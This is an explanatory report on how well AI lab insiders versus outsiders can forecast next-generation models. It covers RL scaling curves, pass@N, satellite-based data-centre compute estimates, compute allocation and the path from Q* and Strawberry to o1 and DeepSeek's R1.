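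Outside language models, scaling laws from small runs have helped with larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used them to train an agent that set a record of 54.0% on Craftax, a difficult game benchmark. For language models, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes the findings so far as "less like a single law than a ledger of what changed". *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that researchers can only confirm an extrapolation across scale by testing it at a larger scale, so more small runs can't settle whether such laws hold for larger runs.

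Companies can run such tests. According to Fortune (2026), Meta describes its Muse Spark model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last before the company trains a bigger one. Meta also says RL on Muse Spark gave "smooth, predictable gains". Its plots show smooth growth in a finished run, which is much weaker evidence than a forecast the company had recorded beforehand.

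### Compute spent on answering

Once training is over, a model can still do better by writing a longer chain of thought or by making several attempts. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 plotted accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, against RL compute in one chart and against the compute used for answering in another. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute added a similar number of points. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so outsiders couldn't use the lines for forecasting. OpenAI also reported that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000.

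Such lines have to bend eventually because scores can't exceed 100%. With repeated attempts, the arithmetic shows where. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts solves a problem, averaged over a test. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and will almost always solve it within 1,000. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

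The average score on a single attempt is not enough to predict pass@N. Suppose that before RL a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, and that afterwards it has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest. RL has raised its single-attempt score from 5% to 63% but lowered its pass@100 from 99% to 70%.

Real models show milder versions of this. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, RL raised the score on one attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task Qwen could rarely do before RL, both of its scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL hardly changed the larger models' scores with 16 attempts, and extra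 pretraining often helped more. But Meta says that Muse Spark's scores with one and with 16 attempts both rose steadily on its training problems.

Adding the expected gain from RL to the expected gain from more inference compute would count some of the improvement twice, because RL partly works by getting a model to solve problems on the first attempt that used to take it many.

Pass@N also requires a way to pick out the correct attempt. A test suite can do this for a program, and a proof checker can do it for a proof. On a question of judgment, a thousand attempts may include an excellent answer that nobody finds.

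Longer reasoning uses more compute on every question. Meta penalised Muse Spark during RL for using too many reasoning tokens, according to *Life After Llama*. Published scores therefore depend partly on how much compute a company allows for each answer. The company can measure the trade-off between score and compute on any finished checkpoint, while outsiders have to wait for the release and can then test only the available settings.

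### Transfer beyond the trained tasks

Khatri and Tan tested their forecasts on new problems drawn from the same collections as the training problems. This is the right way to test a formula, but customers and safety researchers usually care about kinds of tasks that weren't in the training set.

Gains on problems like those used in training do not always carry over to other tests. When Khatri and colleagues used smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, even while the score on held-out training-style problems kept rising. A team tracking only the held-out score would have missed the plateau. Tan and colleagues found that RL on maths improved results on other maths tests, from school problems to AIME, but programming and science scores barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

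Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts on other kinds of tasks directly by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extending them to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were good for maths and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable, so the early data did not show which formula to use. After that, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while a second run, with 5,000 coding problems added, levelled off.

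The effect on other tasks also depended on the base model. Training on the same maths problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tests outside maths. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens because RL changes which strategies a model tries first. On one programming question, for example, Qwen's 16 answers before RL used three approaches, and all 16 afterwards used the same one. Such a change helps on tasks where the favoured strategy works and hurts on tasks that need one the model no longer tries. To predict the result, a forecaster would need to know which strategies the training rewards, which the new task needs, and which the base model already tends to use.

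The scoring rule also limits the forecast. If an automatic check accepts programs that pass a few tests but fail in use, the curve predicts how often the model will pass those tests. Tasks without an automatic check, such as much of the judgment involved in research, may have no reward curve to extrapolate.

### Private environments and public recipes

Companies can respond to poor transfer by training on more kinds of tasks. A forecast of the next model's abilities then depends heavily on the model's training environments, which are the tasks, tools and automatic checks used in RL. Companies disclose little about these environments. Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 and used more varied environments, but the passage, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, gives no amounts. *Life After Llama* reports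 that Meta didn't disclose the original Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods.

Labs usually also withhold their split of compute between pretraining and RL, as well as their failed runs. An outsider who sees only successful curves will think RL is more predictable than it is.

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues released their recipe and curve-fitting code, and Shen and colleagues released their chess models. Open weights from Alibaba, Meta and Google made most of the other experiments possible. From these, an informed outsider can learn the usual shape of RL curves and which changes tend to raise the level where they plateau. Outsiders still don't have the constants for a company's current recipe, which matter more in RL than in pretraining because they vary so much with the tasks.

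Unlike outsiders, a company can also use its new environments to train last year's pretrained model and measure the gain before the next base model exists. This is probably the best forecast available at this stage, although the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma suggest that the same training can affect the next base model quite differently.

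## What knowing next year's cluster sizes adds

Each of these formulas requires an estimate of the planned model's training compute. The company has a target for that number, but outsiders have to estimate it. One source of evidence is the construction of the enormous buildings that house AI chips. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt (GW), roughly the demand of a million American homes, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Outsiders can therefore use satellite images to see much of the next year's data center capacity while it is still under construction.

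### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates each data centre's capacity. Staff first find the site using company announcements, news, commercial databases and social media posts, which sometimes name only a county. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. A modern AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse by its cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

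Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. To count the fans on each cooling unit, staff need a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel or better. Permits provide some of the information that images can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs a permit that lists how many it will install and how powerful they are. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned, which makes permits one of the best sources on capacity that hasn't been built yet.

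Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment gives away the power. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing hardware can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit.

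The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 allows for the rest of the server and other equipment. Epoch usually doesn't know which chips are inside, so it assumes the types the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. It adds up their peak speeds and expresses the total in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1.2 kW each would hold about 48,000 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that makes 120,000 H100e.

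About 80% of Epoch's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch estimates 1,000 MW, there is about a one in five chance that the true value is outside the range of roughly 700 to 1,400 MW. This margin covers only power, and a wrong guess about the chips adds to the error. Unfamiliar designs can cause much larger mistakes. Epoch once mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for a different type and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them at all. Having several sources helps a lot. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

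Missing sites are a bigger gap. Epoch estimated on 6 November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. However, large sites are easier to find than small ones, and flagship training runs mostly need large ones. An earlier dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), covered only 10–20% of global capacity but about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

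### The largest sites and their dates

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. These were the five largest, with the users that Epoch AI had listed for them in June:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | Anthropic |
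| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, which deliver less computing capacity per megawatt. Ranking the two sites by power would therefore put them in the wrong order for computing capacity.

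Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the largest sites by planned final size:

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | second quarter of 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

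Most of the sites open in stages, so a company can train on the first buildings long before the last ones are ready. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have improved.

### How far the dates slip

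In November 2025, Epoch forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the latest estimate is slightly above that. Epoch also expected Prometheus's total power, including cooling, to pass 1 GW in May 2026. The site's IT power was 676 MW in late November 2026, and Epoch puts total power at 20–50% above IT power, so Prometheus had barely reached 1 GW, if at all, six months after the forecast date. The expected completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

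Projections from June 2026 also had mixed results by late November. Abilene reached about a million H100e in November, as predicted. Prometheus was projected to have a million by October but had 770,000. The data-centre company QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was projected to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November, which would have made it the third largest by computing capacity, but it wasn't among the top five. Some of these gaps may come from revised estimates rather than late construction.

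Because the record doubles every seven months, a delay of about three and a half months is equivalent to a 1.4-fold reduction in computing capacity. The date can therefore be as large a source of error as the fans.

Companies' own announcements are less reliable. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data-centre projects due that year could be late, and that as much as 11 GW showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes a 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In images from early April, workers had cleared six plots and started developing only one. Another site linked to OpenAI, in Milam County, was planned to reach 1.2 GW and had one building under construction. The companies denied that the projects were late.

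SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre forecasts, rejects the talk of widespread delays. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites that the big American cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those of other operators. Such small revisions are compatible with widespread delays, since a forecaster who has already discounted unrealistic announcements won't need to revise much when they fail. A check by SynMax, which also sells forecasts, is consistent with this. Someone who took the dates published in September 2025 at face value would have expected 11 GW to come online by June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that list arrived on time, although 10 GW came online across the wider market. The published dates therefore gave nearly the right total but were wrong for half of the listed capacity. That error matters when forecasting one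 company's next model, because the forecast depends on individual projects rather than the market total.

### One site, many possible runs

Suppose that an outsider has a site's capacity exactly right. The compute of a training run there is

training compute = chips in the run × peak speed × utilisation × length in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves in practice. For a site with a million H100e, about the size of Abilene, different but reasonable assumptions give very different runs:

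| Share of the site | Length | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 days | 30% | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Half | 100 days | 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Half | 60 days | 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| A tenth | 100 days | 30% | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |

The smallest of these runs is about the size of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, from 2025, and the largest is ten times bigger. Only the company knows which row it has chosen. A run could also be larger than the first row, since Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards spreading a single run over several sites.

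Outsiders may not even know which company will use the chips. AI developers rent much of their capacity through contracts whose terms are often secret. In June, Epoch projected that the Cedar Rapids site would be the largest in the world by November 2027, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents, but listed no user for the site.

The uncertainty can remain long after the run ends. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI identified the likely site, a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and a likely start in May 2024. Its estimates were still wide, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, each with 80% confidence. If the errors in these two estimates are independent, the 80% range for chip-days spans about a factor of three, not counting uncertainty about utilisation.

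### Experiments use most of the research compute

A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models. Epoch derived these figures from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch also estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, cost roughly half a billion dollars. The other 90% of the research and development compute spending went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

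One company in one year might be unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers that had published their spending before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The share was less than a quarter at all three even though their spending differs by a factor of more than 20, which suggests the pattern is general, but three cases are too few to establish a typical share. The final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

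An annual share doesn't determine the size of a run either. A tenth of a year's compute could be a tenth of the chips all year or all of them for five weeks. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If growth was steady, GPT-4.5's run used between a fifth and a half of the mid-2024 fleet.

The split also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. A company with a popular product may expand its fleet substantially but use most of the added compute for inference, leaving little for training.

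### GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and reports projected that its spending on research compute would rise from $5 billion to $9 billion. Yet GPT-5, the flagship model it released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods for training reasoning models let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though Epoch calls this figure rough and based on limited data.

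OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch, which is outside the company, infers that OpenAI instead trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes more time and compute per experiment, and OpenAI may not yet have had enough training tasks for it. Competitors were also ahead in programming. Lower running costs may have been another reason to choose a smaller model.

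GPT-5 shows how wrong a forecast from hardware can be. OpenAI had trained each whole-number GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Extending that pattern from Epoch's figure for GPT-4 gives 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, about 32 times what Epoch estimates it used. Satellite images of growing clusters would have made the larger number look more plausible.

An insider would have had the right compute figure, but could still have made a wrong forecast from it. Someone who learned in early 2025 only that GPT-5 would use less compute than GPT-4.5 would have expected a weaker model, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. An accurate forecast also required knowing how much reinforcement learning was improving the model.

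Epoch expected training runs to grow with hardware again once reinforcement learning made up a large share of total compute, so it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. More chips make a large run possible, and likely over several years, but they are much less useful for predicting how much compute the next release will use.

### An error in compute, converted into months

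The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, an outsider whose estimate is wrong by a factor f is wrong by

12 × ln f / ln 5

months of growth. The ECI has been rising by 14 points a year, so each month is worth at most 1.17 points:

| Error in compute | Months of growth | ECI points, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Factor of 2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Factor of 3 | 8.2 | 10 |

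Estimates of a site's power are usually off by a factor of 1.4. An outsider's estimate of a run's compute might be off by more like a factor of 3, because the run's share of the site, its length and its utilisation are unknown. In the GPT-5 example, the error was ten times larger than that.

The last column would be right only if compute caused all of the improvement, but better methods also contribute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, combines models' scores with their training compute to separate the effects of compute and methods. Its estimate of efficiency gains is higher than those of earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. If half of the yearly improvement came from better methods, a threefold error would correspond to 5 points, and a 1.4-fold error to only 1.5. Models without reasoning training, which improved by 6 points a year, give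 similar figures of about 4 points and 1 point.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption of fivefold growth a year. That rate describes the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute. If compute for the best models grows only threefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals twelve months of growth instead of eight, and the upper limit rises from 10 points to 14. The error's real effect on the model is the same at either rate, but slower growth in compute means that methods must have produced more of the improvement, so the upper limit is a worse guide to that effect.

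Epoch's trend forecast for September 2026 had a 90% range nine points wide. Knowing a site's exact power instead of estimating it from satellite images would hardly narrow that range. Knowing the planned run's compute could help noticeably if the outsider's estimate had been off by a factor of 3 or more and the training recipe stayed similar.

### Allocation plans and chip deliveries

This comparison may still undervalue what an insider knows, because companies know far more than the size of their buildings. Epoch estimated how much compute each developer used in December 2025. Its 90% interval was 551,000 to 700,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, which mostly used its own two sites in Memphis, and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind interval is wider because outsiders know a good deal about Google's total compute but not how Google divides it between DeepMind, its cloud customers and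 services such as recommendations. Google's allocation plan would reduce that uncertainty more than additional satellite images would.

Ownership can also be misleading about who uses a cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100e that was once part of xAI's training capacity. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. Satellite images would not show the change, but Anthropic gained capacity equal to a quarter of what it had used in December, and xAI gave up about half of its own.

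Knowing when chips will be delivered gives insiders another advantage. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but sold chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, 16 million would have been running by then, and if it took two, 12 million. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported installing chips "within weeks". A company that knows its delivery dates knows when it can start a run. Getting the start date wrong by three months probably means getting the model's completion date wrong by three months too, which is more than the 2.5 months from a typical error in site power.

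Some of this information becomes public anyway. OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. But outsiders can't tell from these totals how much compute a particular training run will use. This is the strongest reason to expect that insiders can forecast their own next model's compute much better than outsiders can, even if everyone can see the data centers.

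A developer's employees don't have this advantage when they predict rivals' models. In an internal memo, OpenAI had to estimate from outside information that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. An OpenAI employee who wants to predict next year's best model, whichever company builds it, needs the allocation plans of at least four other developers and can't see any of them.

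## Whether insiders saw reasoning models coming

Extending the 2023 capability trend into 2025 would have underestimated progress, because the pace of improvement on the ECI more than doubled around the time the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's staff had been working towards such models for years, so if inside knowledge ever made a large difference to a forecast, it should have done so in this case.

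But what insiders knew changed a lot over those years. Someone who expects that some method will one day let models reason knows much less than someone who has seen a particular method work in a small test, and even that test doesn't show that the method keeps improving with more compute.

### Why the old curve gives no warning

A scaling law holds only for the training recipe behind it. None of the models on the GPT-3 and GPT-4 curves had been trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write long chains of thought, so nobody could have worked out from those curves what such training would do.

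Poker researchers had made this mistake a decade earlier. Brown (2026) recalls in *RL for LLMs* that an annual computer poker competition between labs turned into a contest of scaling up models. Noam Brown, who later worked on o1 at OpenAI, was then at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015 his team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Large gains came later from letting the program search for a good move during play. Liu describes the same effect in Go in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*. A lab that only plotted playing strength against model size would have had no reason to expect these gains.

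A small test of a new training method can reveal gains that the old method's scaling curve can't predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest model scores 10% on a maths test and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. If a new method raises the smallest model's score to 25%, one small run has reached a score that would have taken the old method 1,000 times the compute. A second run, with ten times the compute, begins to show whether the new method scales. A score of 30% would mean that its advantage over the old method is constant, 40% that it is growing, and 27% that it is shrinking.

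A company could also test the right method too early, on a model too weak to benefit from it, and conclude that the method doesn't work. RL can only reinforce successes that occur. If a weak model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and gets 16 attempts, it will succeed at least once on about 0.16% of problems, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. A stronger model with a 5% chance on each attempt will succeed at least once on 56% of them.

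### What people expected before November 2023

The idea that models should gain from thinking longer was public well before o1. Andy Jones showed in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for ten times less training compute by using about fifteen times more when choosing its moves. In 2022, Stanford researchers published Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method in which a language model repeatedly creates its own training data. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a model to check each step of a maths solution and used it to pick among many attempts, solving 78% of a sample of hard problems.

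Brown was even more direct when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he would try to generalize the methods from poker and other games, and argued that answers costing a thousand times more could be worth paying for if they included a new cancer drug. So by the summer of 2023, an attentive outsider could know that OpenAI was trying to get language models to reason for longer, and roughly why it might work, but had no evidence that anyone had succeeded.

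OpenAI's staff had expected this for longer. Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the roadmap was fairly obvious internally in 2020, after GPT-3 was trained but before it was released. The roadmap included more pretraining, models that could eventually use a computer, and first experiments with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while answering. He says serious development of reasoning began in 2021.

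But McGrew was speaking in 2025, when everyone knew which items on the list had worked. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three people who built o1 remember much less certainty. Akkaya had expected robotics to be the way forward. Lightman had long tried to teach language models maths and was not convinced at first. Brown recalls that OpenAI's leaders thought something in this direction had to work, but that a lot of the research didn't pan out.

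Even people who agreed on the direction disagreed about the timing. Brown had told OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that reasoning would take a long time to solve, and Sutskever replied that it might not be that hard. The Japanese commentary *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側* quotes Brown's account of the exchange, in which he says he was wrong. TubeGraph, in a machine-made summary of another interview, gives Brown's estimate in late 2021 as at least a decade. Reasoning models took two or three years. A forecaster who had asked both men would have learned that OpenAI was serious about reasoning, but very little about when to expect it.

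Researchers also take expectations of this kind with them when they change companies. McGrew says two colleagues worked on an early project to make models use a computer. One of them left for Anthropic, which later released a computer-use feature, and the other later developed OpenAI's equivalent, Operator.

### Q*, a small test that worked

OpenAI got its reasoning-model result in 2023 by combining existing techniques in a new way, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. The project, first called Q* and later Strawberry, brought together a language model, reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

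Lightman describes the moment that convinced him, without dating it. A model trained with the new method scored higher on maths tests than any of the specialised systems his team had built. Its chains of thought also looked different: when the model got stuck, it would identify its error and go back. Staff had long discussed how to produce this behaviour, and it appeared when they simply had the model think for longer. Brown says they had meant this at least as a baseline.

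The news reached the public within months at most. On 22 November 2023, as Sam Altman was returning as chief executive after the board had fired him, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). It reported that the model, Q*, could solve certain maths problems when given vast computing resources. Q* performed only at the level of grade-school students, but this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters couldn't verify the claims.

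Much of the coverage concerned a letter that staff had supposedly sent to the board. In The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), a person familiar with the matter denied that the board had received such a letter and said research progress had played no part in Altman's firing. The day before he was fired, Altman told a summit that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggests he may have meant Q*, which is possible but unconfirmed.

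The more useful details drew less attention. The Information's *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* reported that Q* could solve maths problems it had not seen before. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of The Information's reporting, the project was based on the belief of Sutskever's team that models would do better on maths and science if they had more time to respond, which the team called "test time computation". Anyone who had read Jones or followed Brown could have connected the reports to a known idea.

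The reported ability to solve grade-school maths problems probably would not have impressed a reader much, because GPT-4 was already good at them. How the model got its answers and how its score changed with compute mattered more, but the reports included little about either. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of language models, was sceptical, and no information public at the time could have shown him to be wrong.

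### From Strawberry to R1

After Q*, OpenAI set up a team under Daniel Selsam to develop the method, which later became part of the larger o1 project. Lightman told TechCrunch that the company backed o1 once the researchers had shown evidence. Researchers at OpenAI have to compete for chips and staff, so a successful small test makes a large one more likely. An employee who sees a project suddenly receive far more chips therefore has some evidence about its results, even without seeing them.

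The public saw no reasoning model for eight months. In mid-July 2024, two months before OpenAI released one, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that the company's latest product was GPT-4o and placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon".

A reader of Reuters that week could have made a better forecast. Tong and Paul's *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* identified Strawberry as the former Q*. One source called it a specialised form of post-training and compared it to STaR. Two others had seen demonstrations earlier in the year in which a model answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. Four people had heard OpenAI tell developers and other outsiders that it was about to release technology with much better reasoning. An internal document described plans for models that would browse the web on their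 own and carry out "deep research". An outsider could infer from this the general method, the subjects in which it would help most, and that a release was close. The reports gave no scores, training details or scaling curves.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and Metz (2024) confirmed that it was the model known internally as Strawberry. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the US mathematical olympiad. The announcement included charts of accuracy against compute. Brown had wondered whether people would notice how much these implied for future models, and was surprised at how many did.

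The table shows roughly when each piece of knowledge became available. The dates for OpenAI are partly inferred.

| Knowledge | OpenAI staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Models should gain from thinking longer | 2020 or 2021 | 2021 to 2023, from papers and public remarks |
| A particular method works on maths | 2023 | November 2023, as an unverified report |
| The method improves with more compute | probably the first half of 2024 | September 2024 |
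| How to train such a model | by mid-2024 | January 2025, from DeepSeek's R1 |

OpenAI's advantage was largest in the last two rows. People who had seen the curves could forecast a large improvement in maths and programming several months ahead, while well-informed outsiders had good rumours. McGrew says that staff training o1 already wanted reasoning models to use tools during their chains of thought. This took about six months to build, and OpenAI released o3 with it in April 2025. Someone who knew the plan could therefore have predicted one of the main differences between o1 and o3 before the public had seen either.

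Although OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought, DeepSeek closed the gap about four months later by releasing R1, with open weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek already had the RL algorithm it used for R1, which it had published in a paper on maths in February 2024. Its quick success suggests that much of what OpenAI knew was that the approach was worth a large investment.

### Insiders who missed it, and rivals who didn't have it

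OpenAI employees did not necessarily see any of this. Tong and Paul's source said that how Strawberry worked was a closely guarded secret even within the company. Some who did know about it weren't impressed. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown describes a colleague who left for a competing lab after OpenAI had discovered the method but before it announced o1. Brown says the colleague had thought OpenAI was making too much of the Strawberry models. After the announcement, people at the new lab reacted so strongly that the lab changed its whole research agenda.

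This is one anecdote from someone with an interest in the story, but it shows two separate failures. The former employee had private information and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The rival lab had many experts, its own scaling experiments and unreleased models, yet it changed direction only after a public announcement.

*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, reports that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about RL with chains of thought. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who often talks to lab staff, wrote the first draft. He presents the claim as something he has heard, and doesn't say who at OpenAI assumed this or when. The claim fits Brown's story, and the mistake would have been easy to make. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Google, Meta and Microsoft were trying various techniques to improve reasoning. Rivals may have had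 the idea but not the working version that OpenAI's staff assumed they had.

If the claim is true, staff can know a secret method without knowing that other labs lack it. An OpenAI forecaster in early 2024 who thought that every lab had the method would have forecast OpenAI's next model well, but would have expected similar models from Google and Anthropic too early. Forecasters at Google and Anthropic had much the same information about o1 as the public got from Reuters. Knowing their own companies' recipes in detail may even have made them more confident in forecasts that left out reasoning.

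Staff may also learn early that a promising method has limits. Buck and Anders think OpenAI employees knew well before outsiders that scaling up RL for agents on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Failures like this seldom appear in announcements or leaks, so knowing about them could give insiders a more lasting advantage than knowing about successes. Outsiders who see the money going into a method may expect too much of it.

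### Chinchilla, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3

Buck and Anders also claim that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it in March 2022, but they give no names or dates. The claim is plausible because the discovery didn't require a new training recipe. Any lab that trained enough models of different sizes on different amounts of data, with properly tuned settings, could have found that models built on the accepted advice were too big.

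Knowing about the correction would have helped with forecasting, because anyone relying on the older scaling law would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve. If the claim is right, several companies found this same unpublished correction through ordinary scaling experiments. Reasoning models, by contrast, came from one company that kept trying new methods until one worked. Scaling experiments are therefore much better at finding mistakes in the current training recipe than at showing what will replace it.

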